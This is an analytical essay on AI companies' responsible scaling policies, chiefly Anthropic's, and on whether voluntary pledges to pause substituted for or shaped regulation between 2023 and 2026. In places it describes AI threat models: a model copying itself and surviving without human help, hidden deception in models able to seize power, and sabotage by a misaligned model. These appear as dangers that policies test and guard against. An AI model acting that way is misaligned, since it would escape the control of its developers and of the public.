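The idea of responsible scaling policies came from ARC Evals, a testing group later renamed METR, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a good policy specifies which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections the developer needs, how the developer will test for danger, whether it will pause if the protections are missing, and how outsiders can check that it complies.

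Anthropic's version sorts models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic (2023) placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon. It would also reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The rule for self-copying had three parts:

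1. Anthropic tests the model on the basic skills it would need to gather resources and survive in the real world. A success rate of 50 per cent across the tasks makes it an ASL-3 model, even if it needs extra tuning to reach that rate, as long as the tuning costs less than 1 per cent of what the training cost.
2. For an ASL-3 model, Anthropic must have security good enough that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. States should be able to steal them only at significant expense.
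3. If the security isn't ready, Anthropic must pause training. It may resume if a closer analysis shows that the test was too cautious. If the model really is close to ASL-3, training has to wait until the security is in place.

Anthropic chose security as the safeguard because it did not expect such a model to escape by itself. It worried that someone could steal the model and misuse it, or improve it until it could survive and spread.

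Anthropic promised to run the tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute counts the operations a training run would have needed without any improvement in methods, so better algorithms bring the next test forward. Anthropic also set the tests to trigger a pause early, aiming for a sixfold margin below the dangerous level. Suppose a model would first trigger the test at 100 units of effective compute and become dangerous at 600. A test at 99 units would find nothing, but the next one, at 396, would trigger a pause in time. With a threefold margin, the danger would begin at 300, and the test at 396 would come too late. The sixfold margin was an estimate, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could put an upper bound on what a model can do.

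Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but no court or agency could make it keep that promise. Its board could amend its responsible scaling policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, the company could loosen the restrictions substantially.

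OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both also tie safeguards to measured capabilities. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic welcomed the pre-summit commitments by more than 16 companies to follow safety and security plans.

### What the authors claimed in 2023

People have described the relation between RSPs and binding rules in four ways:

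- An RSP replaces law, because a company that binds itself doesn't need a government to do it.
- An RSP delays law, because legislators wait to see whether it works.
- An RSP is a prototype for law, because companies try out rules that governments can later make compulsory.
- An RSP is a pause with conditions attached, because the developer agrees in advance when it will stop.

The designers and defenders of RSPs called them prototypes and conditional pauses. The claims that RSPs would replace or delay laws came mainly from critics, though one prominent defender admitted that delay was a risk.

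#### A prototype for law

At the AI Safety Summit in Britain on 1 November 2023, Amodei told governments that RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it" (*Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He did not want Anthropic's text copied into law, since it was a first attempt and almost certainly flawed. He hoped companies would improve on one another's policies while governments turned the best parts into testing and auditing regimes.

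The words "in parallel" suggest he did not want governments to wait. But he set no date and did not say whether a regulator should be able to stop a model. His remarks are as consistent with a law that only required an annual audit as with one that gave officials a veto.

Amodei gave this assurance six weeks after Anthropic's policy took effect, when critics had already accused the companies of trying to head off stricter measures. But Anthropic had already linked the policy to law in its September announcement, which said the company hoped the policy would give "useful inspiration to policymakers". A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) added that the governance of AI risk should be "exportable".

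ARC Evals changed its wording under criticism. Its post, first published on 26 September, originally opened by presenting RSPs as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. It wanted policies that "aren't unduly burdensome", and it looked forward to regulation in the longer term. On 26 October it replaced the "middle ground" phrase with one about broad appeal. It added that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that "we don't intend them as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future". In a footnote, METR explains that some readers had feared it would seem to recommend RSPs over regulation, or over an immediate, global and reliable pause.

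The edit shows that the original wording could be read this way, but not that ARC Evals ever meant it. Both versions describe RSPs as a testbed for later rules, including regulation. The later version also has a passage that would be odd in a plan to avoid binding rules. It suggests that a developer could keep scaling past its own limits if reckless rivals would otherwise create unacceptable risks, but only after "advocating intensively for regulatory action". The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

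Christiano, who had supplied much of the thinking behind RSPs, gave the most demanding account of the prototype. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), he wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He suggested that it could require better safeguards before anyone trained a model larger than existing ones, even if this led to temporary pauses, or limit how fast the effective compute of frontier models could grow. He thought a very good RSP might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold, but he also thought it reasonable to object to calling a company "responsible" if it still caused a 1 per cent risk of extinction.

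Christiano supported RSPs partly because he expected them to make regulation easier. He wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" if he had expected the opposite. He also said he was not a policy expert and was relying on his impression of what more experienced people believed. His statements are therefore better evidence that he was sincere than that his prediction was right.

The British government took up the idea in its own guidance on "responsible capability scaling". The guidance was a step from a company's rule towards a public one, but it did not oblige anyone to stop. *Responsible Scaling*, in which the think tank IAPS compares the guidance with Anthropic's policy, recommends above all that companies define risk thresholds that others can verify.

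#### A pause with conditions

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's RSP, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) that people who wanted a pause should campaign for RSPs. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, so they should ask companies and governments to write that condition into an RSP. Someone who wanted a permanent stop could ask for a condition that was practically impossible to meet.

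He thought this approach had political advantages. Companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than present ones, so he expected them to accept strict conditions on models that did not exist yet. He also thought governments would find it easy to act once 80 per cent of an industry had accepted a standard and the rest were going ahead without it.

Hubinger then described how the policies could lead to safety:

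1. Companies commit to stop when their models reach certain capabilities.
2. Governments use these commitments as the basis for law.
3. For models that might be able to seize power, the law requires developers to understand the model's inner workings well enough to rule out hidden deception.
4. Any company that can't do this stays blocked until it can.

He admitted that nobody knew how to carry out such an inspection in 2023. His plan depended on law, so he was not presenting voluntary policies as sufficient. A reader who reviewed the essay beneath the post at the start of 2025 still complained that the title suggested they were. The reader thought that RSPs might be pauses done right if regulation imposed them, but not if they were voluntary.

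Hubinger's comparison also obscures a difference in the burden of proof. Under a pause, training stops until somebody shows that it is safe to continue, whereas under an RSP it continues until a test gives a warning. If the test misses a danger, an RSP has no effect, while a pause would still be in force. Before the warning, an RSP works like a blocking power, and after it like a licensing law, except that the company itself decides whether it may continue. One of Hubinger's readers said that a pause should end when scientists have a much clearer idea of how to build AGI without a large risk of extinction. No benchmark could yet test for that condition, so nobody could write it into an RSP.

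Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, supported RSPs even though he would have preferred a pause. He disclosed a serious conflict of interest because he was married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would adopt a regulation-backed pause on general AI progress and on production of the most useful chips. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at 10 to 90 per cent if developers built advanced AI soon and in much the same way as they did then.

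Karnofsky expected few people to agree to this, and he worried about partial pauses. For example, if governments banned large training runs but let algorithms and chips improve, progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. RSPs would let people who thought the danger remote agree with him that *some* test result would justify a pause, and argue later about which one. He also thought an American moratorium on training runs larger than existing ones would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even with weak enforcement at first and no limits on chips. He said he had very low confidence in this judgement, but someone using RSPs to prevent a legal halt would not hold it.

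In a later podcast interview, which a reader quotes in a comment beneath *RSPs are pauses done right*, Karnofsky said that a promise to pause regardless of what rivals did "was never the intent". His recollection fits the exception that ARC Evals recommended, but it fits Anthropic's first policy less well. There, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind, except in an extreme emergency. It added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too.

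### The critics of 2023

Simeon Campos, who was working on technical standards for AI, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) that the policies fall short of the methods used in older dangerous industries, which begin by stating how much risk is acceptable. American nuclear regulators, for instance, require reactor designs to keep core damage below one event in 10,000 years. Anthropic named capabilities that would trigger safeguards but gave no figure for the risk that would remain.

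Anthropic's policy called an ASL-3 model "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world by itself, but a legislator reading it could not tell how much risk that allowed. Campos asked whether "unlikely" meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. If five developers each built one such model and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one of the models could persist would be about 41 per cent, 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent, respectively.

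Campos also objected to the exception for reckless rivals, which he called a "white knight clause". He argued that every company could use the clause because every company believes it is one of the good ones. Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version, but he thought ARC Evals was wrong to offer the clause at all.

He predicted that RSPs would weaken regulation rather than replace it. He expected companies to argue that a pause was unrealistic and to push governments to adopt a weak version of their policies as regulation. He thought officials would have trouble spotting the weakness because the policies contained no figures. He therefore wanted companies to call their policies "voluntary safety commitments", to state that governments should not adopt them as public policy, and to link to a list of measures that would be sufficient. The disclaimer ARC Evals published the next day met part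 of his request by calling voluntary commitments insufficient, but it did not advise governments against copying them.

Hubinger replied that the existing policies were indeed insufficient, but he thought Campos had spent most of his essay on a point nobody disputed. Hubinger thought they really disagreed about what would happen after a weak first law. He expected AI's growing economic impact to create many chances to strengthen the law, while Campos thought there would be too little time. California and other states later passed transparency laws that partly support both views. These laws let companies decide most of what goes in their safety plans, much as Campos feared, but they also gave legislators something to strengthen later, as Hubinger would have hoped.

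Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who were campaigning for a stop to AGI development, argued that RSPs drew support away from a pause. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Gabe, 2023), they complained that many people in AI safety privately thought development should stop but publicly praised RSPs, so politicians and investors heard that experts had found an acceptable way to continue. They said that people had often told them they were in the minority, and that companies racing to build AGI used the "middle ground" language against them.

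They also accused Amodei of using his company's policy to make a moratorium look extreme. His remarks on a podcast on 6 October 2023, quoted by another reader of Hubinger's essay, support the accusation. While explaining the policy, he described building as fast as possible and pausing as opposite extremes. He had some sympathy with both, but said a pause "doesn't make much sense to me either".

The charge of dishonesty is weaker. One person who replied to Leahy and Alfour pointed out that someone can want a minimum wage of $20 and honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That October, Karnofsky and Christiano both said publicly that a global pause would be safer. Amodei said publicly that he did not favour one, so only evidence of a different private view could show that he was hiding his beliefs. Leahy and Alfour's account of their meetings is more useful evidence. They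 had a stake in the dispute and named no official who changed position, but they were well placed to hear which arguments their opponents used.

### The substitution argument

The table breaks the suspicion that RSPs were a substitute for binding rules into its premises and compares each with what the policies' designers and defenders wrote or said in 2023.

| Premise | Support in the texts of 2023 |
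|---|---|
| People were pressing for a halt when the policies appeared | Yes. ARC Evals named supporters of a moratorium as one of the two groups it hoped to satisfy |
| The authors offered RSPs as an alternative to an immediate halt | Largely. Hubinger did so openly and Amodei preferred an RSP to a pause. Karnofsky and Christiano would have preferred a global halt but doubted they could get one |
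| They offered RSPs as an alternative to regulation | No. All of them wanted regulation to follow, and most explicitly denied that RSPs could replace it |
| They expected RSPs to weaken support for regulation | No. Christiano and Hubinger expected the opposite, and Karnofsky thought the risk was low |
| They wanted support for regulation to weaken | No, though published texts are poor evidence of private motives |

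The texts therefore support a narrower charge than the one pessimists often make. Several authors offered RSPs in place of an immediate halt. Because pessimists want governments to impose that halt, RSPs were an alternative to one binding rule, but these authors did not offer them in place of law in general.

There is also little evidence of a hidden purpose. Amodei said he had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on the policy for three months, while a co-founder spent half of theirs. Anthropic's security and testing teams had to hire many more people to have a reasonable chance of meeting its requirements. A company that wanted only political cover could have produced a vaguer document with less effort. But the effort is also consistent with a company that sincerely wanted safeguards and hoped to be allowed to design them itself.

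RSPs may have weakened support for legislation even if nobody intended them to. Karnofsky saw that they could lead governments not to regulate, or to write the companies' policies into law instead of doing something more ambitious. But he argued that if voters wanted much stricter rules than companies did, governments would treat the industry's policies as a minimum, and that otherwise an industry standard that included conditional pauses was better than nothing.

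His answer treats public support for strict rules as fixed before the policies appear. Leahy and Alfour complained that RSPs reduce this support by persuading officials that the problem is under control. A legislature that would have passed a strict law might then pass a weak one, and an observer would conclude that there had never been enough support for a strict one. Nobody can check what the legislature would otherwise have done, so this version of the argument is hard to prove or dismiss.

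The clearest sign of delay is Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047, in which the company used its difficulties with its own RSP to argue against giving California more power to act before harm occurred. But Anthropic also accepted compulsory safety plans and liability for developers whose plans fell short, which would have written part of the RSP approach into law.

In 2026 Amodei argued that a law written in 2023 or 2024 would have come too early. That also fits poorly with his speech at the summit, where he wanted governments to work in parallel with the companies. He could mean that governments should have built the capacity to test models before setting detailed requirements, but that would still have meant waiting for the stronger rules.

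### Publishing early and revising

The case for RSPs depends heavily on the idea that a flawed commitment now is better than a perfect one later. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky argued that even ideal regulation would be very hard to design, so somebody should make a first attempt, find its flaws and try again. In 2024, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he extended the argument to if-then commitments in general. He wanted developers to release imperfect commitments early and revise them, because AI might become dangerous before anyone had worked out the details.

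Karnofsky had a point about timing, since Anthropic could write a policy and start testing models within months, whereas a legislature might take years. A published draft also gives critics something specific to attack. Campos, for example, could ask what "unlikely" meant because Anthropic had published its policy. Karnofsky also thought that once people had agreed to prepare for a pause, they could improve the conditions later.

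Campos doubted that they would. He asked for an example from any industry of voluntary standards becoming much more ambitious within five years. He knew of fields, such as aviation, where standards had risen, but that had taken decades and repeated crashes. According to the review beneath Hubinger's essay, Anthropic had still not set out its ASL-4 requirements by the start of 2025, about a year and a half after its first policy. The reviewer also thought it unlikely that 80 per cent of companies would adopt reasonable policies in time if AI advanced quickly.

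A company can also weaken its own commitments. In the second version of its scaling policy, Anthropic added that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* contrasts this with the first version, in which Anthropic had rejected much the same excuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a wholesale rewrite, has a separate appendix for commitments related to competitors.

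Christiano had noticed the problem in 2023. He thought requiring board approval and publication of any changes to a policy was much better than nothing, but he also wanted effective independent oversight of those changes. A law would provide some of that oversight, because a developer's board can't amend a statute.

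## What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic's board can amend its RSP, and version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes the general promise to pause. In 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, had called that promise "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP".

Regardless of intent, a voluntary policy can stop a company when stopping is expensive, as a law would. It can also reassure officials enough that they pass a weaker law or none at all.

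### Earlier retreats

Anthropic had already loosened the rule several times. In October 2024 it changed the self-copying test from a trigger for a pause into a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation. It no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3 safeguards. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin, because the science of testing could not support a precise figure.

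In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it reached the level below. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company first used ASL-3 safeguards that month.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It argued, for example, that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. A regulator might have accepted all of these reasons, but Anthropic didn't need outside approval to make the changes.

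Even so, the duty to stop lasted until 2026. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic had to restrict both release and further training if it could not show that its ASL-3 safeguards were good enough. It could use temporary measures that gave equal protection. If those failed, it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it could not train another model of similar ability until the security was ready.

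Anthropic credits the duty with forcing it to build better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. The safeguards were ready in time, so the duty never forced a long and costly pause, and nobody found out whether the company would have gone through with one.

### What version 3.0 changed

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
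| If safeguards fall behind capabilities | Pause training or delay release | No general duty to pause, but a duty to delay in two competitive situations |
| Safeguards promised whatever rivals do | Everything required at the model's safety level | At least the existing ASL-3 protections |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Define each level by the time the company reaches the one below | Recommend them to the whole industry |
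| Preparing for a pause | Plan the company's finances so that it can afford one | No such clause |
| Public account of the danger | Share test results where possible | Publish a report on the overall risk every three to six months |

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. The two differ clearly for a model that could help a well-funded team of experts create a weapon worse than any past pandemic. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that the team could not get that help, either by using the model or by stealing it. This would probably require security close to level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, a level meant to resist theft by governments. Anthropic itself promises only to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to tell policymakers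 about the most worrying routes to a weapon. It designed the ASL-3 protections to stop less capable attackers.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself is wider for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends controls so strict that even a developer's chief executive could not misuse the model. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, full records of its AI development and a risk report that outsiders review. But the company says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI that advanced.

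Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and missing one does not oblige it to hold back a model. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals, one of which was to launch the security research projects.

### How a rival's position now matters

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. The table compares that version with two later ones in a case where Anthropic's safeguards are not ready.

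| Situation | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Pause | Delay for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
| Rivals are close and all have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| Rivals are close and at least one has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its own requirements | No duty to delay |
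| Anthropic can't tell | Pause | Pause | Use its judgement |

The promise to pause in the older versions applied at every safety level. The duties to delay in version 3.0 apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, which it first defined as models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. A model could help create a biological weapon without meeting that definition.

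Even for highly capable models, the conditions for a delay are hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, and each has an 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards that Anthropic can confirm. If those chances are independent, there is about a 41 per cent chance that all four do. Amodei says the leading American companies are only a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have clear evidence that it is far ahead. The most likely situation is a close race with at least one careless competitor, in which case the policy imposes no delay.

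If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals are dangerous too, its risk report must still compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This is a real check on the chief executive, but nobody outside the company's own governance can withhold approval.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, describes the change as a reversal of the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors were lax. It now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The starting point determines what happens by default when developers in a race are unsure what the others are doing.

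#### Revisions since February

In April Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. The company described this as a clarification, which is fair, because it could already pause without saying so in advance. The added sentence does not specify when a pause will happen. Anthropic used this freedom in the pretraining delay that Amodei announced in November and listed among the company's voluntary actions.

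The July revision changed the threshold at which a model counts as highly capable. The threshold is now met if AI replaces Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if overall AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. In Anthropic's example of such a doubling, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold.

Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI's contributions to research bring it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the speed of progress compared with what it would have been, yet the overall trend is unchanged. The company has decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect a runaway acceleration and a steady trend may continue. But this means the duty to delay would begin only after AI had taken over much more of the research.

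### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In February the company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

It also gave three more practical reasons:

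- **Tests gave unclear answers.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave an ambiguous result, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and other companies to require safeguards. Instead, politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
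- **Some safeguards were out of reach.** RAND considers its highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the May 2025 policy already required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show otherwise. Unclear results therefore did not make the rule harder to follow, although they did, as the company says, make it harder to convince outsiders.

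However, the rule was about to become harder to follow. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to show that it had reduced the risks from a misaligned model to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. In Anthropic's favour, it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and risk reports now cover some of the same material, but the company no longer has to conclude that the risk is acceptable before it continues.

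The third reason is the strongest, because a company can't keep a promise to do the impossible. But Anthropic had always known that its safeguards might fall behind, which is why its 2023 policy included a promise to pause if they did.

#### Defenders and critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he gave his personal view. He expected some people to be upset that the company was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast". He replied that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

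The second part of his reply is accurate from October 2024 onwards. As Williams and Freund point out, the first version made an exception of this kind only for an extreme emergency, and even then Anthropic promised to consult governments before loosening its restrictions. A reader in 2023 had good reason to think that ordinary competition would not release the company from its promise.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to view it more favorably. In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for careless rivals, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the last option, partly because a company that would have to pause after declaring that it had reached a threshold has a reason never to declare it. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. They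 also think a pause would have been a credible alarm, whereas a report in which the company called the risk too high but defended a release would attract far less attention.

Anthropic could also have promised to pause for a limited time, say three months, and then publish its reasons for continuing or stopping. A short fixed pause would still have warned others of the danger, while limiting how far Anthropic fell behind its competitors. The November delay suggests that a company can hold back for several weeks without losing its place at the frontier.

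Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reported that on the day the rewritten RSP appeared, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and the Pentagon threatened to cancel a $200 million contract. That dispute concerned Anthropic's rules for customers, which are separate from the RSP, so the timing is poor evidence that the Pentagon influenced the rewrite.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

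The other two companies had conditional policies before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

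Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 went further in one respect. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless every relevant company adopts them, and warned that Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic similarly separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their policies, but two of them, including Google DeepMind, had reserved the right to do so a year earlier.

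All these clauses rely on marginal risk, the danger that one company's model adds to what already exists. If terrorists can choose among five equally helpful models, withdrawing one changes almost nothing. Each of the five companies can truthfully say this, so all five models stay available, even though withdrawing them all would remove the danger.

The clauses can also trigger one another. Suppose a fourth company releases a model that gives real help with biological weapons and has hardly any safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its requirements, as long as they stay above the fourth company's. Google DeepMind may decide that a costly safeguard no longer achieves much. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because not all of its competitors have strong safeguards. The least careful company can thus lower the standard for everybody without any company breaking its policy.

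OpenAI's conditions would slow this process because the company would have to announce and defend the change. Anthropic's promise to keep its ASL-3 protections sets a minimum that does not depend on what rivals do. Unlike these commitments, a law would apply to the fourth company too.

### Whether pledges displaced laws

If voluntary policies kept laws from passing, we would expect developers to have cited their own policies when arguing against bills, and legislators to have mentioned those policies when they declined to act. Pledges could also have shaped the laws that did pass by leading legislators to settle for the companies' own plans.

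#### Developers' arguments

Developers have used voluntary arrangements to argue for weaker laws, as Anthropic did with its RSP in the July 2024 letter on SB 1047. OpenAI's 2025 request to California is a clearer case, because it would have let a voluntary agreement with a federal agency replace compliance with a state law. The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in 2026 would have gone further by letting a developer's own safety plan protect it from lawsuits.

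In June 2025 Amodei called for a transparency law, partly because voluntary policies might not last. Eight months later Anthropic was still publishing its policy but had withdrawn the most demanding promise in it, the promise to pause.

#### Legislators' reasons

There is much less evidence that legislators relied on pledges. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he did not argue that the companies' promises made it unnecessary. Anthropic blames the slow progress in Washington on a preference for growth and competitiveness. The company has an interest in this explanation, since the alternative is that its own policy helped reassure politicians. But it also fits congressional Republicans' attempt to ban state AI regulation for ten years, which would be an odd step if they mainly believed that safety policies were working.

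Leahy and Alfour's complaint that RSPs reassured politicians remains unproven, because legislators rarely explain why they did not pass a bill and private reassurance leaves no record.

#### Laws built on the companies' plans

Pledges had their most visible effect on the content of laws, which made part of a voluntary practice compulsory within about two years. Anthropic says its RSP and similar policies informed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, which require developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. This is the best evidence for Amodei's description of RSPs as prototypes.

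Writing and publishing plans became compulsory, but the promise to stop, which had set the first RSP apart from an ordinary safety policy, did not become law. SB 1047 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but SB 53 has no such ban. A company that must follow its own published plan can still rewrite it, so a law of this kind would not have prevented Anthropic from deleting its promise.

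Such laws may even discourage strong promises, because a developer may face a penalty for breaking a voluntary promise to pause but not for declining to make one. Legislators could remove this incentive by writing minimum requirements into the law, as the FRONTIER Act would do through binding regulations.

#### One document for the law

Mowshowitz charges on thezvi that Anthropic has one document for the law and another "for real." He is referring to Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the RSP.

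Anthropic's explanation is that it wants to keep the RSP short enough to focus on the measures it considers most important, while laws cover other obligations and define their terms differently. In the RSP, "catastrophic risk" means threats on the scale of human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems, whereas SB 53 defines the term with specific thresholds. The company also says that it discloses much more in its roadmap than existing laws require.

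Both accounts can be true, but because the documents are separate, the state can enforce only the compliance framework, even if the RSP contains a stricter promise. Legislators could require companies to include in their filings every safety commitment they have published elsewhere. Companies might respond by publishing fewer commitments, which is one more reason to put the important ones in the law itself.

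### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

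The accord is a more obvious candidate than any RSP to substitute for legislation, because the government took part in it. A president can point to the signed promises when asked why there is no law. The timing was also awkward, since the FRONTIER Act was before the House and OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules earlier that month. An outside auditor with no legal power can report a problem, but a company that disagrees may carry on.

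The accord does have an advantage over a single company's policy. Its signatories include Meta and xAI, neither of which is known for voluntary restraint. If every signatory admits auditors, each will know more about what the others are doing. That would address part of the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the promise to pause, though only among the companies that signed.

The signatories' later conduct is evidence against the suspicion that they wanted the accord instead of a law. In November, Amodei welcomed the accord for advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators, and in the same essay he proposed legislation that would go much further. A better test will be whether the White House or members of Congress cite the accord as a reason not to pass a bill like the FRONTIER Act.

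### The developers' turn to statute

In the same essay, as thezvi quotes it, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", even though his own company has the best-known voluntary policy. This is consistent with version 3.0, in which Anthropic wrote that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers. They would decide which companies had to argue that their systems were safe, and whether the arguments were good enough. This comes close to licensing, but Anthropic did not specify whether a developer with an inadequate argument would have to stop.

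Soon after the policy appeared, Williams and Freund argued that if Anthropic can't act safely alone because its competitors won't, it should push harder for strong regulation than it had been. The June framework and the November principles partly address this criticism. The October draft bill does not, because it would have replaced state laws with a blocking power so narrow that the government could seldom use it.

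Pessimists in 2023 feared that voluntary promises would weaken the law, but in February 2026 Anthropic gave the lack of government action as one of its reasons for weakening its promise to pause. If that account is right, the RSP was never a stable alternative to regulation, because its strictest part depended on regulation arriving before that part became hard to keep.
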